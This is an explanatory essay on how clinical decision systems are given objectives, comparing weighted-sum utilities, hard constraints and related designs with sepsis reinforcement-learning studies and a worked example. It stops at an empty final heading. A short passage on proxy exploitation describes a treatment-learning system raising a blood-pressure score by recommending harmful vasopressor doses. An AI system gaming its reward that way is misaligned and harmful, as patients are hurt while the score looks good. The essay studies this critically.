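# Constrained and multi-objective alternatives to a single scalar utility in clinical decision systems

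## What clinical decision systems are told to aim at

A clinical decision system is software that takes in facts about a patient and recommends a treatment or sets one directly. To compare treatments, it needs a definition of a good result. This is usually a scalar utility, a single number that scores each possible result so that the software can rank any two options. But a drug can lengthen life, injure some of the people who take it, and require all of them to spend a day a week in a clinic. Someone has to decide how much of one effect is worth how much of another before they can be combined into a single score.

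Clinical decision systems vary in how much they do on their own. An insulin-dosing controller repeatedly reads a patient's blood glucose and adjusts the insulin supply. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, trained several on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, using a score built from an index of glucose risk with extra penalties for extreme highs and lows. For intensive care, researchers use the charts of thousands of past patients to work out which doses seem to have been associated with survival, then offer the resulting policy to doctors as a suggestion. A language model can advise on treatment based on what a clinician types. AI Consult, a tool that clinics in Kenya used in 2025, ran in the background of the electronic record, suggested diagnoses and treatments in line with national guidelines, and flagged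 concerns in green, yellow or red. Clinicians did not have to follow its advice, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

### Outcomes and their stand-ins

An outcome is a result that people care about for its own sake, such as being alive in a year. A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for it. Designers rely on proxies because outcomes come late, occur rarely or go unrecorded. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, death may come days after the decisions that mattered. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, warn that a shorter-term goal, such as holding a certain blood pressure, may not track survival closely.

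The danger is proxy exploitation, known in machine learning as reward hacking, in which optimisation raises the proxy while the outcome it stands for gets worse. For example, a system that scores points only for keeping blood pressure above a set level could score well by recommending large doses of a drug that narrows the blood vessels, even for patients whom those doses harm, because the score does not include the harm.

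A proxy can improve while the outcome stays roughly the same. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners in 16 Kenyan clinics, to work with or without AI Consult. The odds that expert reviewers judged a treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the officer had the tool. Treatment failure within 14 days, the trial's main outcome, was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a modest benefit. This isn't exploitation of the proxy, since there is no sign that patients did worse, but someone who saw only the plan ratings would have expected a clearer benefit to patients than the trial could find.

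### Learning a treatment policy

Sepsis is the field's standard test case. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors usually set a target for mean arterial pressure, traditionally above 65 mmHg, give intravenous fluids until these stop helping, and then add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, in which fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure, die in hospital. Doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids against vasopressors, and a single pressure target for all patients looks increasingly doubtful.

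A treatment policy is a rule for choosing a patient's treatment from the known facts about them, possibly at several stages. Statisticians call it a dynamic treatment regime, and *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) treats the two as equivalent. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding such a rule. These methods represent the patient at each moment as a state (vital signs, blood tests, earlier doses), the treatment as an action, and the desirability of the result as a number called the reward. They then search for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is a scalar utility regardless of which factors the reward includes.

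The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of Boston hospital records, and divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks. For each block, the software placed the patient in one of 750 states, as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes, and suggested one of 25 actions, each combining one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five of vasopressor. The reward was based on survival at 90 days, with a penalty for death. The resulting policy gave less fluid than doctors had given. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas doctors had given them 17% of the time in the records of the hospitals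 used for the final test.

Later researchers adopted much of this. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) tabulates 13 sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour blocks. The AI Clinician moved towards bedside use more slowly. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study* records a plan to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units, after an earlier stage in which off-duty clinicians looked at batches of patient data.

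Survival is about as solid an outcome as medicine has, but a reward that counts only survival treats all survivors alike, though one may go home well and another with lasting organ damage. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They had a language model read discharge summaries and grade each patient's course from 1 to 5, learned a reward from the grades, and used one algorithm to train policies on several rewards. The policy trained on the grade-based reward was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, at about the same mortality. These findings come from records, and the policy was not tested on patients, but they suggest that changing only the reward changes what the software recommends. The grade is also a proxy, since it comes from a language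 model's reading of a doctor's summary.

Other designers reward measurements taken during treatment. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark whose sepsis reward combines a smoothed version of the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, with a penalty for vasopressor use. It leaves blood lactate, its safety measure, out of the reward and reports it separately. In one comparison, letting the policy choose the timing of its interventions lowered the average organ-failure score slightly, from 7.23 to 7.16, while the share of time with lactate below the danger line fell from 91.5% to 88.4%. Both differences are small relative to the variation between patients, so they illustrate how organ failure may improve while lactate worsens, but they are weak evidence that this happened. Combining the two measures into a single total would have hidden this possible trade-off.

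### Judging a policy from old records

Trying an unproven policy on very sick people is hard to justify outside a formal trial. Researchers therefore turn to off-policy evaluation: estimating from old records how a policy would have done, without trying it on patients. A common method reweights the past. Each patient *i* gets a weight *wᵢ*, which is a product over all the time steps of

(probability that the new policy gives the treatment the patient received) ÷ (probability that the doctors gave it)

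and the estimated value of the policy is Σ *wᵢGᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *Gᵢ* is the patient's total reward. Patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends count for a lot. The rest count for little or nothing.

Few patients end up contributing to the estimate. If the policy allows exactly one treatment at each step, a single mismatch sets a patient's weight to zero. If doctors' choices matched the policy 80% of the time, independently, at each of 13 steps (the average length of a stay in the data Gottesman and colleagues used), about 5.5% of patients (0.8¹³) would match at every step. Sun and Tang therefore report an effective sample size, (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*², which shrinks towards one as a single patient comes to dominate the estimate.

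Gottesman and colleagues used such estimators to evaluate four policies: a learned one, the doctors' own, one that picked treatments at random and one that never treated anybody. The typical estimates were close together and most had wide spreads, so it was hard to tell which policy was best. An alternative method, which first fits a model of how patients respond, gave estimates that varied less but were less accurate. Survival earned +100 and death −100, with a small discount for delay. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, although a policy would score only about 50 if every patient survived.

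The errors can also favour bad policies systematically. Sicker patients get more drugs and die more often, so treatment appears deadly unless the state captures how sick each patient was. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Almost none of these patients in the records had gone without treatment, so there was no data to contradict the recommendation. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) reports that a "zero-drug" policy has scored well against current practice under the same methods that researchers use to defend learned policies. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains that doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so the records of those who died under treatment get weights near zero and their deaths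 barely affect the policy's score.

The AI Clinician's main result is an off-policy estimate of 84.5 for its policy against 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to +100. Komorowski and colleagues picked the policy from 500 candidates by a cautious lower bound on its estimated value, then tested it on records from 128 other hospitals. Testing on new hospitals guards against luck in the first set of records, but not against a bias that both sets share. An off-policy estimate is another proxy, this time for how patients would fare, and choosing the policy with the highest estimate can exploit errors in the estimate, as any other optimisation can.

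Work from 2026 makes the weakness easier to measure without removing it. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark, turns the Boston records into a fixed simulator in which anyone can compute a policy's survival rate exactly. With 713 patient states and 25 treatments it needs 17,825 entries for what happens next, and the records support only 2,238 of them. The benchmark fills in the rest by assuming that a rarely given treatment works like the average of the commoner ones in the same state. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, compared this with a second rule, under which a rarely given treatment kills the patient:

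| Policy | Survival, averaging rule | Survival, lethal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 78.2% | 41.6% |
| Treatments picked at random | 78.0% | 0.8% |

The lethal rule is a stress test, and a treatment that doctors seldom give may still be safe. But a benchmark on which random treatment scores as well as doctors measures little about doctors. Alif and colleagues found that only 6.6% of comparisons involving a policy that uses rarely given treatments hold up regardless of what one assumes about those treatments.

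Off-policy evaluation sometimes works. Frost and colleagues tested it on simulated patients, so they could compare its estimates with the controllers' actual results. The estimates were reasonably accurate when the records kept their natural timing. When the researchers followed the usual practice of averaging the same records into two-hour or four-hour blocks, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times higher than the actual results. They also reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from existing data. Three had tested the policy in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulator, and 45 had relied on existing records alone.

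### Five designs, two tests and a shared example

The form of a policy's aim matters more when nobody can be sure how well the policy achieves it. A system with a scalar utility usually adds up the outcomes with fixed weights and picks the option with the highest total. A hard constraint sets a limit, such as a maximum risk of serious harm, that an option must meet before its other merits count. A lexical priority ranks the outcomes by importance, so that a lower one matters only when options tie on all those above it. A display of the Pareto-optimal options leaves out any option that another option beats on at least one outcome and at least matches on the rest. A satisficing rule accepts any option that meets a stated standard, without looking for the best.

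Two tests apply to each design. The first is resistance to proxy exploitation, meaning how far optimisation can follow a faulty measure before something in the design impedes it. The second is whether clinicians and patients still choose among the trade-offs. A right to overrule the software doesn't guarantee this, because if the software has already traded survival against harm, using weights that nobody at the bedside has seen, they can only accept or refuse the result. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) calls "decision support" a misnomer for most current tools, because they give doctors a finished conclusion that competes with the doctor's own judgement.

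In this invented example, which is small enough to work by hand, a patient with a serious illness has five possible treatments. For each treatment, the table gives the chance of being alive after one year, the chance of serious harm from the treatment, and the number of days a month it takes up.

| Option | One-year survival (%) | Serious treatment harm (%) | Treatment days a month |
|---|---|---|---|
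| A | 90 | 20 | 12 |
| B | 88 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 84 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 83 | 11 | 9 |

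## A single scalar utility

The simplest scalar utility is a weighted sum. For the five treatments in the table, write *S* for one-year survival and *H* for serious harm, both in percent, and *D* for treatment days a month. Then

U = *S* − *a*·*H* − *b*·*D*

where *a* is the number of percentage points of survival that one point of serious harm costs, and *b* is the number that one treatment day a month costs. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, five more people harmed in every hundred count for as much as one more death, and so do ten more treatment days a month for all hundred. Option B then scores 88 − 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 85.2. Four pairs of weights lead to four different choices:

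| Weights (*a*, *b*) | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.05 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 83.5 | 77.9 | 81.5 | A |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 77.7 | 79.9 | B |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 74.0 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 77.0 | 73.0 | C |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 53.0 | D |

Option E loses to C under any positive weights, because C has better survival, less harm and fewer days. The default weights from here on are *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, under which B scores highest, but only 0.4 above A. With *b* at 0.1, B is the best option for any *a* between 0.16 and about 0.58.

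A scalar utility can be any formula that gives each possible result one number, not only a weighted sum. It could multiply length of life by quality of life, or penalize the tenth day of treatment more than the first. But most composite outcomes, in which researchers merge several clinical outcomes into one score, are weighted sums.

### What the utility theorem proves

The main reason to think that one number is enough is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It concerns lotteries, which are options with uncertain results and known probabilities. Every treatment is a lottery in this sense. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out the theorem's four axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences. In clinical terms, with *p* ≽ *q* meaning that the patient finds *p* at least as good as *q*, they are:

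- Completeness: for any two treatments, *p* ≽ *q* or *q* ≽ *p*. The patient may find them equally good but is never unable to compare them.
- Transitivity: if *p* ≽ *q* and *q* ≽ *r*, then *p* ≽ *r*.
- Independence: *p* ≽ *q* exactly when *αp* + (1 − *α*)*r* ≽ *αq* + (1 − *α*)*r*, for any probability *α* above zero. Suppose a patient prefers one drug to another, and then learns of a 30% chance of needing surgery instead, whichever drug they choose. That shared chance should not reverse the preference.
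- Continuity: if *p* ≽ *q* ≽ *r*, some mixture *αp* + (1 − *α*)*r* is exactly as good as *q*. Take full recovery, lasting kidney damage and death. At some risk of death, a gamble between recovery and death is just as good as kidney damage for certain.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the treatment with the higher expected utility. A treatment's expected utility is the sum of each result's probability times its utility. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so *c*·*u* + *d* represents the same preferences for any positive *c*. Because *u* assigns values to results rather than treatments, the same utilities still apply when a new trial changes the probabilities.

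The theorem doesn't show that *u* is a weighted sum of survival, harm and burden, and it doesn't supply any weights. It also doesn't put two people's utilities on a common scale, since each person's zero and unit are arbitrary.

Two alternatives to a scalar utility each drop an axiom of expected utility theory. Pareto comparison drops completeness, because it cannot rank a treatment with better survival against one that causes less harm. Lexical priority drops continuity. If avoiding death always comes first, even the smallest risk of death is worse than kidney damage, so no gamble between recovery and death is exactly as good as kidney damage. Representing such preferences requires a list of utilities compared in order, as Hausner proved in 1954.

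### Asking people for the weights

The standard gamble is nearly the continuity axiom posed as an interview question. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, which concerns people with brain tumours, describes the usual version. An interviewer offers a choice between living in some state of health for certain and a gamble with probability *p* of perfect health and 1 − *p* of immediate death. The utility of the state is the value of *p* at which the person has no preference between them. Someone who would accept at most a 15% risk of death to be rid of kidney damage gives life with that damage a utility of 0.85.

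Another method, the time trade-off, replaces risk with time. If eight years in full health seem as good as ten years with the condition, the weight is 0.8.

Health economists use such weights to calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They multiply the time a person spends in each health state by the weight of that state, then add up the results. Perfect health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0, so four years at a weight of 0.75 come to 3 QALYs. NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, compares medicines by their cost per QALY gained.

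Interviewing every patient would take too long, so researchers survey the public and apply the results to patients' questionnaires. The EQ-5D-5L asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, with five levels of severity for each, which makes 3,125 possible states. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports time trade-off interviews covering 102 of those states. A statistical model supplies weights for the rest. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that NICE has used these weights since 27 August 2026. It also notes that critics question whether the model's assumptions have enough support.

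*Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists the restrictive conditions that must hold for multiplying time by quality to be a valid summary of someone's preferences. The weight of a health state must not depend on how long it lasts. People must be willing to give up the same fraction of their remaining life for a given improvement, however much life they have left. They must also be risk-neutral, so that one extra year for certain is worth the same as an even chance of two years or none. Studies of such gambles consistently find that people aren't risk-neutral, which may be one reason the standard gamble and the time trade-off persistently give different weights.

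A weighted sum makes a stronger assumption, that the outcomes don't interact. With the default weights, the formula for U amounts to giving each patient 100 points for being alive after a year, subtracting 20 for serious harm and 0.1 for each treatment day a month, then averaging. It subtracts the same 20 points for harm whether the patient lives or dies. If 100 people receive treatment A, 90 might survive and 20 suffer serious harm. If all 20 are among the survivors, 70 people survive unharmed. If ten of the 20 die, 80 do. The weighted sum is 84.8 in both cases, though most patients would surely want to know which one applied. Scoring each combination of survival and harm separately would distinguish the two cases and still give a scalar utility, but someone would have to answer more questions to supply the numbers.

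### Where learned policies get their weights

Designers of clinical reinforcement learning usually set the weights by hand. The simplest reward is a fixed bonus for survival and an equal penalty for death. *medR* (2026) criticises this reward as too noisy to learn from, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good care. When it compared rewards for sepsis and mechanical ventilation, the survival-only reward produced the policies with the lowest returns. The comparison relied on old records, but the complaint is common and explains why designers add measurements taken during treatment to the reward.

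These additions imply exchange rates that are easy to miss. In the sepsis reward of *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), survival adds 15 points and death subtracts 15. Each one-point rise in SOFA, the organ-failure score, subtracts 0.125, and a rise in blood lactate subtracts 2·tanh(rise), which levels off at 2. A one-unit rise in lactate subtracts about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA on its 24-point scale. The designers took this part of the formula from earlier work on sepsis. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same form, with constant weights that clinicians chose in advance.

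The same 2026 reward also includes a 10-point penalty for violating sepsis guidelines. To keep training stable, the designers multiply the total by 0.1 and limit the result to between −2 and 2. Leaving the smaller terms aside, a guideline violation lowers the score of a patient who survives by 10 points, from 15 to 5 before scaling. For a patient who dies, it should lower the score from −15 to −25, but the limit is equivalent to a minimum of −20 before scaling, so the violation lowers the score by only 5 points, half the intended penalty.

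A measure that depends on the treatment can also distort the weights. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes the MedGym benchmark, explains that SOFA scores the heart and circulation by vasopressor dose. A policy can therefore improve the score by giving less of the drug, whether or not the patient's circulation has recovered, so part of the weight meant for organ failure is applied to drug use instead.

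Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, tried to infer the weights from doctors' decisions. They assumed that doctors try to choose the best treatment for each patient but sometimes fail, then looked for the weights that best explained who had received antidepressants in a study of bipolar disorder. These drugs may relieve depression but can set off mania. With one set of weights for all patients, the estimated weights were 0.039 on depression and 0.961 on mania. When the researchers let the weights vary with the patient's characteristics, the average weight on depression rose to 0.334.

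A second analysis, which weighed depression against side effects, was even less stable. The weight on depression fell from 0.601 to 0.100 when the researchers let doctors' reliability vary between patients while keeping a single weight for everyone. Yet the two resulting policies had nearly identical estimated results for both outcomes, so the records gave little basis for choosing between very different weights. Doctors' estimated average chance of picking the better of two options was also only 43% to 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which is a problem for a method that treats their choices as evidence of what patients want.

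Tan and colleagues, who had a language model grade discharge summaries, learned a reward from the grades without writing down any weights for organ support or complications. They paired patients with different grades and fitted a total reward *R* for each patient's course of treatment, using a model in which the probability that course *i* is better than course *j* is

exp(*Rᵢ*) ÷ (exp(*Rᵢ*) + exp(*Rⱼ*))

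The grades are fairly reliable. Three clinicians reviewed 150 of the summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the training procedure requires a bigger difference in reward for a bigger difference in grade, and it treats all one-grade steps alike. The numbering of the scale therefore introduces a judgement about the value of life, because the step from 2 (death after a long and largely irreversible illness) to 3 (survival with severe complications) counts for as much as the step from 4 (partial recovery) to 5 (good recovery).

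The learned reward correlated more strongly than a survival-only reward with days free of organ support (0.48 against 0.38) and less strongly with mortality (−0.57 against −0.64). Whether this shift in emphasis is an improvement depends on how much recovery should count relative to survival, which was the original question. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that learning a reward from preferences or language doesn't remove the value judgement, and wants researchers to treat sensitivity to the reward as a primary analysis. If small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, the results show a problem with the reward specification rather than a best policy.

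### The case for stating the weights

The best defence of a scalar utility is that people who refuse to state weights use them anyway. Suppose a doctor consistently gives B to patients like the one in the example. If the doctor's preferences fit a weighted sum, then 10*a* + 4*b* must be more than 2, or the doctor would choose A, and 6*a* + 5*b* must be less than 4, or the doctor would choose C. Further choices narrow the range of possible weights. If a colleague's choices imply quite different weights, similar patients get different treatment depending on who is on duty. A written utility applies the same trade-off to all similar patients, and outsiders can check it.

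People can calculate who would lose from a change of weights only if the weights are written down. For example, researchers commissioned by NICE used the new EQ-5D weights to recalculate 39 past decisions about medicines. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. It rose by a median of 59% for medicines that treat other conditions without lengthening life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis. The 59% figure is uncertain because it comes from 11 estimates and most of the QALY gains were very small. NICE also expects little effect on patients' access, because a modest price cut could offset the change. Still, anyone with an interest in migraine treatment could see from these figures who stood to lose.

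However, the defence assumes completeness, meaning that a person can compare every pair of options. A doctor who must treat a patient today may pick B without being able to say whether it is better than A. Inferring weights from that pick mistakes a forced choice for a preference. The theorem doesn't rule out such cases, because it applies only to people whose preferences are complete.

The weights are also hard to determine in practice. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) points out that eliciting utilities from each individual is slow and that the answers can depend on framing and context. Large surveys don't remove the uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues scored 7,169 people's answers to one questionnaire with two sets of weights, one from a survey of the United Kingdom and the other from a survey of England. The averages were almost the same,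 at 0.891 and 0.885, but among people who rated their own health as very bad they were 0.243 and 0.313, mainly because the two sets weight pain differently. The weights were therefore least certain for the sickest people, the group intensive-care software is meant for.

Better tools may help elicit personal weights. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, used an online survey to construct a set of weights for each of 874 people. The sample wasn't representative, and members of the public who have time for a survey are much easier to question than patients in septic shock. Personal weights look feasible for planned treatments, where patients have days or weeks to think.

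Personal weights matter because patients can differ a lot in what they value. Yu and colleagues give the example of a 14-year-old boy, short but with no diagnosed cause, who might think two years of daily hormone injections worthwhile for even a possible 2 cm of height, while his doctor gives more weight to rare side effects. In the worked example, a hospital that uses the default weights gives every patient B. For a patient whose own weights are (0.1, 0.05), this is a small mistake, since B scores 86.6 on that patient's scale and A would have scored 87.4. A patient with weights of (1.5, 1.5) loses far more, since B scores 61 and D would have scored 75. For that patient, getting B instead of D is as bad as a 14-point drop in the chance of surviving the year. This is a strong objection to using the same weights for everyone, but a much weaker one to scalar utility itself, which works just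 as well with a different *a* and *b* for each patient.

Weights also go out of date. The set that NICE has replaced came from interviews in the 1990s, and NICE argues that what people consider important about their health has probably changed since then. A single patient's values can change too. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people who become paraplegic suffer badly at first but less as they adapt, which the general public tends not to anticipate. A patient may therefore give different weights before a disabling treatment than two years later, and the utility theorem does not determine which to use. Stated weights are easy to revise, but the old weights already affect every dose a trained treatment policy recommends, so changing the weights means retraining and re-evaluating the policy, usually with the same kind of old records.

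## Hard safety constraints

A hard constraint needs only a limit on harm, which a designer may be able to set even without knowing how much survival would justify a given amount of harm. Suppose a hospital wants the best one-year survival among treatments with at most a 10% chance of serious harm. In the worked example, this limit rules out A, at 20%, and E, at 11%, and B has the best survival of the remaining three. Lowering the limit to 9% rules out B as well, so the choice becomes C. That one-point change lowers survival by four points, from 88% to 84%. It also lowers the chance of serious harm by six points, from 10% to 4%, because no treatment in the table falls between those two risks.

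### The constrained decision problem

When treatment has several stages, the usual formal model is a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the patient's present state and treatment. The model keeps the states, treatments and reward of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds safety costs, which are running totals of things that should stay low. A safety cost might go up by one point each time a patient's blood oxygen drops below a threshold. The task is to

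maximise V(π) subject to Cⱼ(π) ≤ ξⱼ for every safety cost *j*

where π is the treatment policy, V(π) is its expected total reward, Cⱼ(π) is the expected total of safety cost *j*, and ξⱼ is the limit on that cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this version is so popular. Costs add up over time exactly as rewards do, so algorithms built for rewards can handle both.

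The standard way to solve the problem is to turn the limit back into a weight. With a single safety cost, the software looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of V(π) − λ·(C(π) − ξ)

This expression is a Lagrangian, and λ is its multiplier. While λ is fixed, the software is maximising an ordinary scalar utility, reward minus λ times cost. After each batch of simulated patients it adjusts λ. In MedGym, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, the rule is

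λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average cost − ξ))

with η a small step size. If the policy has been causing too much harm, the penalty on harm goes up. If there is room to spare, the penalty comes down. With unlimited data this procedure converges to the best policy that meets the limit, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026).

The weight that leads to the same choice as the constraint is called the shadow price. In the worked example, ignoring treatment days, the utility is *S* − λ·*H*. B beats A if λ is above 0.2, because B has two points less survival than A but ten points less harm. B beats C if λ is below 0.67, because C has four points less survival than B but only six points less harm. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.67 therefore leads to B, as does the 10% limit. The 9% limit corresponds to a weight between 0.67 and 2. Lowering the limit from 10%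 to 9% thus moves a hospital to a different range of exchange rates between harm and survival, though the hospital may think of it as a small tightening.

### Kinds of limit

Researchers use "constraint" for at least four kinds of limit, which protect patients to very different degrees. In the table, *aₜ* is the dose at step *t*, and a breach is a reading on the wrong side of a threshold.

| Limit on | Condition | Example in sepsis |
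|---|---|---|
| An action | *aₜ* ≤ maximum, at every step | The vasopressor dose never exceeds a set maximum |
| A patient's state | No breach at any step | Oxygen saturation never falls below 92% |
| Average cost | Expected number of breaches ≤ ξ | Patients have at most one low reading each, on average |
| The probability of a breach | P(any breach during treatment) ≤ ξ | At most 5% of patients ever have a low reading |

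A cap on an action is easy to enforce, because the software controls the dose and can reduce any higher recommendation to the maximum. It doesn't control how the patient's body responds, so a limit on the patient's state is much harder to guarantee. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that designers often enforce state limits with a safety filter outside the learned policy. Control-IQ, the software in one commercial insulin pump, has both kinds of limit. It gives an automatic correction dose at most once an hour, and it stops the background supply of insulin if it predicts that glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL within 30 minutes. The state limit has to use a forecast because insulin can't be removed once it is in the body.

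A limit on average risk protects patients as a group but may do little for a particular patient. A policy that exposes half its patients to a 20% risk of serious harm and the other half to none has an average risk of 10%, so it meets a 10% limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is in each half and what they gain from the risk, which the average does not show.

Limiting the average number of breaches is also different from limiting the chance of having one. Take 100 patients with 20 oxygen readings each. If five patients are below the threshold at all 20 readings, the average is one low reading per patient, and 5% of patients have a breach. If every patient has exactly one low reading, the average is the same but 100% have a breach. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable average limit can guarantee a probability limit,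 although the two are not equivalent. The guarantee holds because the probability of any breach is never greater than the expected number of breaches, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use. A designer who wants at most 5% of patients to have a breach can therefore cap the expected number at 0.05 per patient. But this cap is stricter than necessary, because it would reject the policy under which five patients have all the low readings, which already meets the 5% target.

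Software that checks safety limits only at decision times can miss breaches in between. For example, a policy that checks a patient every four hours might find normal oxygen each time, even if it dropped dangerously between checks. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) limit the probability of a breach at any moment of treatment. They prove that a strict enough limit at decision times keeps the patient safe in between with high probability, and they let the policy choose when to check next.

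### A constrained policy for sepsis

The most fully developed clinical example is OGSRL, from *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested it on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, the Boston database used to build the AI Clinician. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks. At each block, the policy receives 13 patient variables and sets the doses of fluid and vasopressor. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA organ-failure score, so it rises as the patient's organs recover.

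Yan and colleagues added two physiological limits: oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour. Low urine output is an early sign of kidney injury. The optimisation caps only the expected total penalty for falling short of these limits, so some patients can fall below both thresholds under a policy that satisfies the constraints.

The method's other safeguard, which the researchers call a guardian, keeps the policy close to recorded care. It is a classifier that learns which combinations of patient state and treatment are common in the records. In the experiments, it estimated how densely the records covered each combination and marked the sparsely covered ones as out of bounds. Each step out of bounds counts toward a separate limit, which should discourage "zero-drug" policies for the sickest patients. Earlier methods penalized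 rarely given treatments. The guardian also restricts patient states, because a series of common treatments can still take a simulated patient into a state that the records barely cover, where the predictions are unreliable.

Yan and colleagues trained versions with and without each safeguard. Agreement is the share of decisions in which the policy's doses came close to the doctor's:

| Version | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
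|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | Near 0% | No usable estimate |
| Physiological limits only | Near 0% | No usable estimate |
| Guardian only | 57% | 2.3% |
| Guardian and limits | 55% | 1.4% |
| Doctors' own care | – | 6.3% |

The paper's main result is a fall in estimated mortality from 6.32% to 1.38%, a 78% reduction. The full version also had about half as many blocks with low oxygen as the doctors' care, and about 20% fewer with low urine output.

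Most of the improvement seems to come from the guardian. With the physiological limits alone, vasopressor doses changed from one block to the next about 12 times as much as under the doctors, which no intensive care unit would accept. The guardian alone reduced low urine output by 19.0%, and adding the limits increased the reduction only to 19.6%. The limits may have lowered estimated mortality further, from 2.3% to 1.4%, but the estimates varied by about half a percentage point between training runs. The two versions also used different training algorithms, so the limits may not explain the whole difference.

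The 78% figure is weak evidence about real patients. It comes from a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar patients in the records, and the policy was trained in a simulator of the same kind. If the simulators wrongly predict that a dose helps, the policy will learn to favour that dose and the test will reward it. The 13 facts also leave out blood pressure and lactate. The simulator therefore treats patients who differ only in blood pressure as identical, so it can't separate the effect of a vasopressor from the reason for giving it. The records cover only about three days around the onset of sepsis, so the estimate probably misses later deaths.

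One reason to use a simulator anyway is that reweighting old records is unreliable when the data are sparse and nobody knows the probabilities behind the doctors' choices. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which applies a similar safeguard to weaning patients off heart pumps, makes this point. A simulator avoids that problem but introduces its own errors. Alif and colleagues warn that results on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark are not clinical evidence, and the same caution should apply here. The OGSRL results do show that a policy can stay close to recorded care while scoring better than doctors in a simulator, which the unguarded versions could not do.

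Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the guardian may prevent the policy from finding good treatments that doctors haven't tried, and that its boundaries come from statistical patterns a clinician can't easily inspect. The researchers prove that, under some technical assumptions, a policy will probably meet the original limit in reality if it meets a limit in the model that has been tightened enough to cover the model's errors. Such safety margins are sensible, but they can lower survival. In the worked example, a margin of one percentage point on a 10% limit moves the patient from B to C, which lowers survival by four points.

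### MedGym's lactate limit

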